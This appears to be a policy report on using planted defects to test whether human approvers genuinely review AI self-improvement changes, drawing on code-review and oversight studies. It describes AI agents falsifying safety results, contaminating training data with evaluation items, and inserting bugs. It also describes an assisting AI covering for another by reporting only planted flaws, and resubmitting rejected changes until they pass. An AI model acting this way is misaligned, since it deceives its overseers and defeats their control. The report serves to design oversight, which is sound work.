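# Seeded-flaw catch rates as evidence of human approval under an international agreement on AI self-improvement

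## The human-approval rule and the seeded-flaw test

A seeded-flaw test checks whether the people who approve changes to an AI system examine those changes first. Inspectors hide known defects among the changes awaiting approval, then count how many of these defects the approvers find. The test would support a proposed kind of international agreement under which no AI system may improve itself or another AI system unless a human approves. Such a rule needs a test like this because a person can sign an approval without reading what it covers.

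No known agreement uses seeded-flaw tests. The idea draws on proposals for verifying AI agreements and on fields that already test people or laboratories with planted material. Applying it to AI approvals is an inference from those fields.

### The red line

The rule's usual wording comes from a March 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings among scientists from different countries. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines, the first of which would bar any AI system from copying or improving itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The same red line covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities. This matters in practice because developers mostly get better AI by training a new model, and a system could train its own successor without modifying itself.

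The wording has two conditions in it. Approval means that a human agrees to the change; assistance means that a human takes some part in making it. A seeded-flaw test bears only on approval. (An AI system that did all the work and then got a very careful signature would pass the test and still, on a strict reading, cross the line.)

Under another of the five red lines, no AI system should consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely, or able, to cross the other lines. Human approval depends heavily on compliance with this red line, because the approver will often read an explanation that an AI system wrote. IDAIS also asked for methods to make the red lines testable before there was a real risk of anyone crossing them, and put the burden of proof on developers. It did not specify what a human must do for an approval to count.

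Thirteen researchers from Western and Chinese institutions took up that gap a year later. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, observed that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". They had held a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government policy, and came out of it with four recommendations for the companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") AI:

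1. Understand the safety-critical details of how AI systems are trained, tested and shown to be safe, even after AI agents have taken over much of that work.
2. Have tools that detect AI agents inside the company when they badly misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs.
3. Tell the home government quickly about potentially catastrophic risks that come out of AI-accelerated research.
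4. Protect critical AI software well enough that neither outsiders, insiders nor the AI systems themselves can steal it.

The first two should be in place by the time AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define that as the point when doing without the agents would reduce the company's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. The other two belong to a possibly later point, when agents could rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities with little computing power or human help. They say these thresholds are meant to aid discussion and don't bind any person or company.

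The first recommendation comes closest to a standard for approval. Clymer and colleagues want developers to understand the facts about how their models are made, not just record them, and to let AI systems judge safety evidence only when there is a compelling reason to trust those systems. But they give outsiders no way to measure understanding. A seeded-flaw test partly addresses this, because someone who understands a change ought to notice when something in it is badly wrong.

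They also describe what could be wrong. An AI agent with goals its developer did not intend might generate training data that carries dangerous knowledge or goals into the next model, falsify the results of a safety experiment, or put bugs into code. An AI system that monitors other AI systems might fail to report what it sees. In each case, the approver would see what looks like ordinary work.

### One change on its way to a training run

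In an invented example, an AI agent at a developer works on the training data for the next model. It notices that the current filter throws away many worked solutions to programming problems. It rewrites the filter to keep them, trains two small models to compare the two filters, and measures a gain on a coding test. It then submits a package for a human to approve or reject, containing 600 lines of code, a sample of the data, the comparison results, and a one-page summary that the agent also wrote.

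This package is a *self-improvement step*, a proposed change to an AI system's training, code, data or tools meant to make it or its successor more capable. The developer's software holds the package at an *approval gate*, where such a step must wait for a human decision. The *approver*, here an engineer, opens the package and decides. If she approves, the software releases the job and thousands of chips begin to train the next model on the newly filtered data. Some months later, that model may propose the next change.

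Suppose that, along with the programming solutions, the new filter lets in the questions and answers of a test that the developer uses to decide whether a model is dangerous. The next model will pass that test because it has memorized the answers, so the result will tell the developer nothing. The agent's summary contains no hint of this defect, which the agent may or may not have noticed. An approver who reads only the summary will see that the coding score went up and may approve the filter. She could find the defect by searching the newly admitted data for the test's questions, which might take an hour.

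The log entry holds a change number, a name, a time and the word "approved", whether or not the reviewer searched the change for flaws. Nobody can tell from the entry whether she was *rubber-stamping*, which means approving a change without examining it well enough to find a serious flaw.

More detailed logs help a little. If an approver spent ninety seconds on 600 lines of code, an inspector would be right to ask about it. But an approver can leave a window open for an hour while doing something else, and can have an AI system write thoughtful-looking comments. The approval rate is also ambiguous, because approvers who let through 99 changes in 100 may be careless or may be reviewing good proposals. An inspector cannot tell which decisions were right, even from a complete record, without knowing which changes should have been stopped. If a change contains a planted defect, the inspector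 knows that it should have been.

Not every use of AI in AI development would need to go through such a gate, and where to draw the line is disputed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, treats self-improvement as a spectrum. In a passage quoted by Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Amodei puts routine work at one end, such as AI-written code for filtering data, which Anthropic and other companies have used for years. At the other end he puts models that build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. He calls this "full RSI" (for recursive self-improvement) and thinks AI may be capable of it soon. The invented filter change above is near the routine end but could still ruin a safety test, so an agreement that exempted all routine work would miss it. If the agreement covered everything, approvers would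 have so much to review that they would probably start approving changes without checking them.

The pressure on them is already growing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

### The test in five steps

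The body that runs the test would be an *inspectorate*, an international organisation that checks compliance with the agreement. In its simplest form the test goes like this:

1. **Write the flaws.** Specialists prepare changes that each contain one known, serious defect. Such a defect is a *seeded flaw*. They also choose *clean changes*, in which they plant nothing.
2. **Seal the key.** The *answer key* is the secret list of which changes carry seeded flaws, where the flaws are, and what an approver must do to count as having caught them. The inspectorate fixes it before the test starts, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards to suit the result.
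3. **Plant.** The changes go to the approval gate in the same form, and through the same channel, as any other proposal. The approvers do not know which ones carry flaws. A safeguard behind the gate keeps a flawed change out of any real training run, even if an approver lets it through.
4. **Record the decisions.** For every change, the inspectors note whether the approver let it pass or stopped it, and the reason given.
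5. **Score.** The inspectors open the key and compute two rates.

The *catch rate* is the share of seeded flaws that the approvers find and stop. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of clean changes that they wrongly stop as flawed. Suppose the test has 100 changes, of which 20 carry seeded flaws and 80 are clean, and the decisions come out like this:

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
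| Changes with a seeded flaw | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Clean changes | 4 | 76 | 80 |

The catch rate is 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%.

Either rate alone is easy to fake. An approver can catch all 20 flawed changes by stopping everything, including the 80 clean changes, or avoid false alarms by passing everything, including the flawed changes. An approver needs some knowledge of the changes to achieve both a high catch rate and a low false-alarm rate.

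A signature log doesn't show whether approvers can tell flawed changes from clean ones. The approvers in the table stopped 20 changes and passed 80. A colleague who read nothing and stopped 20 of the 100 at random, to look strict, would produce a log with the same totals. On average, though, only 4 of the random refusals would fall on flawed changes, and the other 16 would fall on clean ones. Even if the inspectors counted those 4 as catches, both rates would be about 20%.

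Inspectors should not count every refusal of a flawed change as a catch, so the key has to define one. An approver who refuses the filter change because the code is badly formatted has not noticed the danger, and the change will pass once the agent tidies the formatting. A catch should therefore require the approver to point to the defect, or at least to the part of the change that contains it. Clean changes also need a rule, because "clean" only means that the inspectors planted nothing, and the code may still have bugs of its own. If an approver stops a clean change over a genuine defect, the inspectors should not count that refusal as a false alarm, since doing so would penalize good work.

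Both kinds of error matter. If the four missed flaws had been real, the changes containing them would have gone into training runs. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a developer with 1,000 sound changes a month would have 50 of them delayed needlessly, and its managers would soon press the approvers to be less strict. Whether 80% and 5% are good enough depends on the *pass mark*, the result that the agreement requires of a developer.

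### Where governance stands in December 2026

Politicians and companies produced several documents on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026. None of those described below legally requires anyone to obtain human approval for a self-improvement step.

The proposal with the most governments behind it is an appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on September 21. Heads of state and government, a few foreign ministers, and the president of the European Commission signed it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day. Neither the United States nor China was on the list. The signers want companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess risks. They also want UN member states to explore an international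 institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". An inspectorate would fit naturally within that institution. However, the text does not mention self-improvement, and it demands that AI remain under human control without specifying what control would involve.

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, published a more specific reply by its policy director on September 28. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement at once, until research has made it safe, and cited the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, in support. It also called for investment in hardware verification, or technical ways to check how AI chips are used, as groundwork for a deal that includes both China and the United States. The statement is not binding,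 and a limit on self-improvement would not settle how to judge the changes that remain allowed.

The following day President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page accord has four layers: internal controls on frontier models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized part of its terms as "police yourselves". Planted flaws would still be useful to an auditor assessing a control that consists of a human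 decision. The signatories could adopt the seeded-flaw test without a treaty, but they could also drop it at any time.

On November 9 the French presidency added a declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), whose signers affirmed a common responsibility for building safe and secure AI.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a speed limit on AI self-improvement. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using that model to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. No legislature has passed this proposal into law, but Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

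Critics thought that was far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. Lifland was kinder, and estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait applied to every model improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, while a 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would delay it by about two weeks. These estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty.

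For the human-approval rule, the length of the waiting period matters less than what happens during it. An inspector can verify the wait comparatively easily from the dates when training ended and when the model first began working on its successor. But an approver who has 90 days could examine the change or simply sign on the last afternoon, so a speed limit allows time for review without providing evidence that any took place. Another of Amodei's principles comes closer to providing that evidence by requiring developers to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's and verify that safety controls operate as described.

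Speaking in Barbados on November 23, at the close of a summit on AI safety, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to back it with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) lists agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight as the suggested starting point. A day later, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A Secretary-General cannot impose any of this on states. If states do negotiate a testing regime, they will have to decide whether it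 covers only AI models or also the people who approve changes to them. No proposal found so far prescribes seeded-flaw tests for those people.

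## What a catch rate can show about human approval

Inspectors who report a catch rate of 80% have seen something narrow: some approvers stopped 16 planted defects out of 20. The agreement is about something much broader, namely whether humans really decide which self-improvement steps go ahead. Getting from one to the other takes a chain of inferences:

1. The approver caught the seeded flaws.
2. So she examined the changes that contained them.
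3. So she examines changes generally, including when nobody is testing her.
4. So she would catch real flaws.
5. So her approval is meaningful.

Any of the four "so"s can fail while the others hold.

### From a caught flaw to a meaningful approval

If the approver has to point to the defect, a catch is good evidence that she examined the change. But she may have been alerted to that change because somebody leaked the key, or because it looked odd for reasons unrelated to the defect, such as an unfamiliar coding style or a timestamp at three in the morning. An approver who has learned to recognise planted changes can examine those carefully and approve everything else without checking it.

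Missing a flaw doesn't prove that a person failed to look for it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew some Python a coding agent and six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. One task was to total a member's charges, and the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

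Participants made 71 attempts at these tasks, and in 65 of them they did some checking beyond the compulsory minimum. In 23 attempts the checking was generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but in five of those they did not see what it meant. Most people who missed a defect had done some extra checking. Their approvals still count as rubber-stamping as defined above, but an inspectorate should record who did extra checking, because telling people to try harder won't help those who are already trying.

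Suppose the approver did examine the planted changes. She may have done so only because she suspected a test. One participant in the same experiment, after learning of a failed task, thought "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on. Once participants had seen their results for the first three tasks, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of that. Alertness may also wear off fast. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. (Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is suggestive at best.)

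Some organisations plant false threats to change how their staff behave. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, describes software that projects fictional threats onto X-ray screens to keep security staff attentive. This helps safety but complicates measurement, because approvers who expect planted flaws don't represent approvers who don't expect them. One way to avoid the problem is to keep planting flaws permanently, so that approvers always work under the conditions in which they are tested.

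Inspectors could also measure how much a warning changes the catch rate. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which sets out a planted-error procedure for checking AI judgment in science, includes a comparison between neutral conditions and an explicit audit. Inspectors could copy this by sending some changes through as usual and others with a warning that they may contain defects. If approvers catch 85% of the flaws with the warning and 30% without it, they know how to find flaws but mostly aren't looking. If they catch 30% either way, the problem is skill, time or tools.

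Whether evidence that an approver examines changes is also evidence that she catches real flaws depends on how closely the seeded flaws resemble real ones, as discussed below. But even an approver who would catch every real flaw may not be giving meaningful approval. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things an overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. A catch is fairly direct evidence that she had the information, but much weaker evidence that she had the power to change the outcome. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, and advisers had formal authority to overrule it. According to EDPS, some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing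 so because they feared scrutiny from higher up.

Refusals also have to be final. If each approver independently catches 80% of flaws, an AI agent that keeps resubmitting a flawed change to new approvers has about an even chance of getting it approved within three tries. The approvers' skill makes no difference to changes that never reach an approval gate.

Approving a change requires judging whether it should happen, as well as checking it for defects. A change could have no bugs, honest test results and a clear summary, yet make the next model far more capable than its developer can control. A careful human might want to refuse it even though there is no defect to catch. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide for organisations that use algorithms to make decisions about people, similarly warns that attention to how well humans intervene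 can hide the larger problem that the decision itself is unethical. A seeded-flaw test measures whether approvers notice when a change is not what it appears to be. Other evidence, such as records of defect-free changes they refused and their reasons, is needed to show whether they consider if a change should happen at all.

### Detecting rubber stamps and grading review

An inspectorate could use a catch rate to find out whether approvers are rubber-stamping or whether their review is good enough. These two questions are easy to confuse, and answering them takes very different amounts of evidence.

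Rubber-stamping is cheap to detect. Suppose a rubber-stamper catches 10% of seeded flaws, because a few are glaring, and a real reviewer catches 80%. The inspectors plant 10 flaws and require at least 4 catches. If each flaw is an independent trial with catch probability *p*, the chance of exactly *k* catches is

C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* flaws out of 10. Adding this up from *k* = 4 to *k* = 10 gives about 1.3% for the rubber-stamper and 99.9% for the real reviewer. Ten flaws are enough to tell them apart almost every time.

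The calculation depends heavily on each catch being independent of the others. If all ten flaws are variations on one trick, an approver catches either all of them or none, depending on whether they know the trick. Ten flaws then provide about as much information as one, and a rubber-stamper with a 10% chance of knowing the trick passes the test 10% of the time. The same problem arises if one tired approver reviews all ten in an afternoon.

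Passing this test also shows little more than that the approver is probably not a rubber stamp. An approver who misses half of all flaws will still catch at least 4 of 10 about 83% of the time. To learn whether an approver's review is good enough, inspectors must distinguish between people who all really review but catch flaws at different rates, and ten flaws are too few for that. Suppose the agreement requires an 80% catch rate and inspectors pass anyone who catches at least 8 of 10. They will fail 32% of approvers whose true rate is 80% and pass 38% of those whose true rate is 70%. Using more flaws would reduce this uncertainty, but it has drawbacks.

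Testing approvers with more seeded flaws cannot determine what catch rate is high enough. Approvers who catch 95% of real flaws will more likely than not miss at least one of the first 14. Whether that is tolerable depends on how often flawed changes arrive, how serious the flaws are, and what other safeguards back up the approvers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and a catch rate is at most one input to that.

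Existing law doesn't supply a catch-rate threshold that the agreement could adopt. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to detect anomalies and override the system, but it sets no detection rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking compliance. An auditor can go down a checklist, such as whether the overseer was trained and whether there is a stop button, which takes little effort but may reveal little about whether oversight works. Or researchers can observe whether overseers detect bad outputs, which takes much more work and produces results that may not carry over from one context to another. The paper also warns that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant. A seeded-flaw test is of the second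 kind, so the catch rate approvers achieve on data filters is weak evidence of how well they review changes to chip-level code.

### Why seeded flaws must resemble real ones

A single catch rate is an average over different kinds of flaw, so it depends on how many of each kind the inspectors plant. Suppose there are three *flaw classes*, groups of flaws of the same kind and severity that inspectors score together. In this invented example the approvers' skill is the same throughout:

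| Flaw class | Catch rate | Share of test | Share of real flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that plainly does the wrong thing | 95% | 70% | 10% |
| Safety-test questions leaking into training data | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Falsified experimental results that look normal | 20% | 10% | 60% |

In the test, the approvers catch 0.70 × 95% + 0.20 × 60% + 0.10 × 20% = 80.5% of the flaws. In real work, they catch 0.10 × 95% + 0.30 × 60% + 0.60 × 20% = 39.5%. The rates differ because the inspectors planted the flaws that are easiest to write, which are often also the easiest to find, and not because anyone cheated or got tired.

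Nobody knows the real mix of flaws, so a developer can't correct the catch rate by copying that mix in the test. A developer's records list only the flaws that somebody caught. With the numbers above, the caught flaws would split roughly 24%, 46% and 30% across the three classes, because most of the falsified results got through unrecorded. A test that matched those records would give a catch rate of about 56%, still well above the true 39.5%.

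Inspectors also cannot judge well how hard a flaw is to catch just by looking at it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, the share of attempts in which participants fixed the hidden defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and a pilot had not revealed the difference. These tasks were all short Python functions by the same research team. Difficulty would probably vary more in a test package that mixes data, training code and experimental results.

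There is also reason to think that real AI errors differ from the ones people think to plant. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that AI systems make errors at rates and in patterns that reviewing their outputs does not detect. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that empirical research on oversight consists mostly of controlled studies with artificial verification tasks and proxy measures, and argues that this research is disconnected from what overseers do at work. A seeded-flaw test is an artificial verification task. Planting flaws in a developer's real stream of changes makes the setting less artificial, but someone still has to invent the flaws.

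The average catch rate matters least when an AI agent is trying to hide a defect, which is the case that worries people most. Such an agent would look for the class of flaw that approvers catch 20% of the time and ignore the rest. The useful figure is then the lowest catch rate among the serious classes, and adding easy flaws to the test should not be able to raise it. Inspectors should therefore score each class separately and treat any overall rate as a convenient summary.

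### Sensitivity and willingness to refuse

An approver can catch nearly every flaw by rejecting nearly every change. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) describes an automated gate that did this. The gate had to accept or reject 500 successive modifications to a small neural network that steered a simulated robot, and it rejected everything after step 42. Over the whole run, it accepted about 2% of the unsafe modifications and about 1% of the safe ones. Its catch rate of about 98% would have looked excellent to anyone who didn't also see its false-alarm rate of about 99%.

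Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, can be used to interpret the two rates together. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to human oversight of AI. We can assume that every change arouses some suspicion in the approver. Her suspicion of clean changes follows a bell curve around a low average, and her suspicion of flawed changes follows a curve of the same width around a higher average. She refuses a change when her suspicion passes a threshold.

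*Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it for this basic version of the model. At zero she can't tell flawed changes from clean ones at all. The threshold is her *response criterion*, which reflects how willing she is to refuse. Inspectors can estimate sensitivity from the two rates:

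*d′* = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). The approver who caught 80% of seeded flaws with 5% false alarms has a *d′* of about 2.5. The colleague who refused 20 changes at random has a *d′* of 0.

All three of the following approvers have the same sensitivity, about 2.5:

| Willingness to refuse | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
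|---|---|---|
| Low | 56% | 1% |
| Medium | 80% | 5% |
| High | 95% | 20% |

If the agreement demanded a 90% catch rate and ignored false alarms, only the third approver would pass, though she is no better at telling flawed changes from clean ones. A developer could move its approvers from the middle row to the bottom one overnight by telling them to refuse more changes. They would then stop 200 of every 1,000 sound changes instead of 50, and the developer could tell them to relax again once the inspectors had left. A limit on false alarms would discourage this.

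Willingness to refuse also depends on how common the approver believes flaws to be. To keep expected losses as low as possible, she should refuse a change when the evidence favours "flawed" over "clean" by a ratio of more than

(share of clean changes ÷ share of flawed changes) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

Suppose a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm. If an approver with a *d′* of 2.5 knows that 20% of the changes in a test are flawed, the ratio is 0.16, and by following the rule she will catch 98% of the flawed changes, with 31% false alarms. If only 1% of the changes in her ordinary workload are flawed, the ratio is about 4, and she will catch 75%, with 4% false alarms. She is equally skilled and conscientious in both cases. A test with a much higher share of flawed changes than ordinary work can therefore inflate the catch rate, even if every seeded flaw is perfectly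 realistic, provided that the approvers know or guess how high that share is.

Recommendations from an AI system can also change how much evidence people demand. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the usual measures of performance and reliance can miss this change. Approvers at a frontier developer will almost certainly work with an AI system that gives them recommendations.

### When an AI assistant finds the flaw

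In the earlier example, a data filter lets a safety test's questions into the training data. An AI assistant might scan the package before the approver opens it and report, "Possible contamination with safety-test items, see sample 4,112." If she then clicks "reject", the flaw does not get through, and comparison with the key shows that somebody pointed to it, but it is much less clear that a human caught it.

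Data protection regulators have faced a similar problem for years, because European law treats decisions made only by a machine differently from those in which a human takes a real part. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a hiring process in which a manager weighs up the successful candidate's score, profile and answers. A hiring manager also clicks to reject another candidate because of a low automated score, but the ICO does not count that click as meaningful involvement. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) similarly considers a decision to be in effect automated if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it.

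Inspectors could score assisted review in three ways. Take 20 seeded flaws, of which the assistant reports 16, and compare a careful approver with one who does whatever the assistant recommends. The figures are invented:

| What inspectors score | Careful approver | Approver who follows the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The whole process, assistant included | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| The person without the assistant | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
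| Only flaws that the assistant wrongly passed | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Scoring the whole process measures what the developer does in practice, and it is the best guide to how many flaws get through. But it barely distinguishes the two approvers, and may even give the wrong one a higher score. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking with signal detection theory and finds that when the AI is more accurate than the human, being more willing to accept its advice improves performance. A developer that wanted a high whole-process score could therefore train its approvers to simply go along with the AI.

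Taking the assistant away clearly separates the approver's contribution from the assistant's. But it tests the approver on a job she no longer does, and anyone might miss a flaw in 600 lines of unfamiliar code without search tools or automatic checks. Approvers would also realize they were being tested, unless outages were common.

The catch rate on flaws that the assistant wrongly passed comes closest to measuring what human approval is supposed to add. If the human never catches a flaw the assistant missed, removing her would not make the process any worse at detecting flaws. EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. The Dutch guide gives the example of an assessor who interviews a job applicant and finds little sign of leadership, then starts to doubt that judgment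 after seeing that an algorithm has given the applicant a 9.

If the assistant misses a fifth of the flaws, inspectors must plant about 50 to get 10 that it misses and that can therefore test the human reviewer. They could instead try out flaws on a copy of the assistant and use only the ones it misses, or replace the assistant's report with a false "no problems found". PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* reports that the regulator's draft suggests a similar method for ordinary decisions, called "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives its assessors deliberately wrong outputs.

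Inspectors should expect even good approvers to score low on flaws that their assistant misses. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that a person with an alarm system should use two thresholds, refusing more readily when the alarm sounds and less readily when it doesn't. An approver with a reliable assistant is therefore right to relax somewhat when it reports nothing. Her pass mark for the flaws it misses should be lower than for flaws in general, but well above zero.

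The case for counting assisted catches as human approval starts from the agreement's purpose, which is to keep dangerous changes out of training runs. Stopping a flaw serves that purpose even if a machine found it. People have always reviewed code with tools, without anyone crediting the tools with the review. As AI agents submit more and longer changes, the alternative to assisted review may be no real review. Some assisted catches also plainly involve human judgment. An approver who gets the alert, opens sample 4,112, finds the test questions and works out how they got there understands the defect as well as if she had found it unaided.

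However, the rule requires human approval because AI systems might be wrong or untrustworthy, and the assistant is an AI system. It may be the same model as the agent that wrote the change, with the same blind spots. Clymer and colleagues want developers to have a compelling justification before they let AI systems judge safety evidence. A high catch rate on seeded flaws doesn't provide one if the worry is deliberate concealment. An assistant covering for the agent would have no reason to hide the inspectors' flaws. It could report all of them, earn a perfect score, and stay silent only about the defects the agent had introduced.

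That last argument seems strong enough to rule out giving assisted catches full credit. They should count towards the adequacy of the whole process, since they do stop flaws. But a catch should count as evidence of human approval only if the approver contributed something that was not in the assistant's report. The answer key could require this, for instance by including the line of the filter that let the leaked questions in, which she would have to trace. A developer could also have approvers record a verdict before they see the assistant's, as some radiologists already do, according to EDPS. This takes longer, but it records what the approver found unaided on every change that comes to the gate, including those with no planted flaw.

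## How often human reviewers catch seeded flaws

A pass mark for approvers makes sense only if people can reach it. No known experiment has measured how often approvers at an AI developer catch serious flaws in self-improvement steps, so the nearest evidence comes from programmers reviewing code and scientists reviewing papers. Most of it is discouraging, because reviewers who aren't told what to look for typically find half of the planted defects or fewer.

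### People reviewing AI-written code

In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people working with a coding agent fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. They noticed four more but failed to fix them. If approvers only had to point to a defect to match the answer key, these participants would have scored 32 catches, or 45%.

The share of defects fixed rose with skill, from 17% for the six beginners to 39% for the 23 intermediate programmers and 57% for the seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so a developer can't assume that staff who use AI all day review AI-written work well. It also can't rely on how sure they feel, because in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was more informative. Participants averaged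 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself.

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-generated assertions, which are statements of what a piece of code should do. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were similarly confident in both cases. If we treat these figures as a catch rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 26%, sensitivity (*d′*) is about 0.6, far below the invented approver's 2.5, which now looks optimistic. Explanations in ordinary language did not help the programmers overall, which is a bad sign for approvers who rely on an agent's one-page summary.

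Both experiments used planted or deliberately varied errors. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) studied 14 coding sessions in which the AI-written code had security flaws of its own. Only two participants caught any that the task hadn't mentioned. One saw immediately that a profile-update feature accepted whatever user ID came with the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were further security concerns, and it described a kind of attack the participant hadn't thought of. If flaws reported by the AI don't count as catches, only one person in 14 made one. The sample is tiny, but nobody chose these flaws to be easy or hard to find.

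Two larger or more closely instrumented experiments planted defects without scoring whether anyone found them, but they are still useful for deciding how a planted change should look. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code, three of which contained a total of eight seeded bugs. Some engineers left no comments even on the buggy code, and partway through the researchers made at least one comment compulsory. Engineers rated identical code as lower in quality and less secure when it was labeled as a junior engineer's work. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference.

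Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (*Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners and found that they looked for up to 60% longer at code labelled as AI-written, though people had written all the code. Their eye movements suggested no change in how thoroughly they read it. Neither experiment shows that a label changes the catch rate, and in Butler and colleagues' data, the author's rank didn't even change the number of comments. But inspectors can avoid any such effect with little effort by giving seeded flaws and clean changes the same mix of author labels as ordinary work.

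### Telling reviewers what to look for

The largest improvement in any of these experiments came from a change in the instructions. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java code for registering users on a website. They had planted two well-known vulnerabilities in it. When a database error occurred, the code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

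One group received no special instructions. The researchers told everyone else that they were interested in security problems, and gave some of them a checklist as well.

| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
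| The same, with 7 items chosen to fit this code | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues describe the instructed participants as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Across both vulnerabilities, the share found rose from 12% to 54%, or about 4.5 times, which is still a large increase for one extra instruction. The checklists produced no measurable further improvement.

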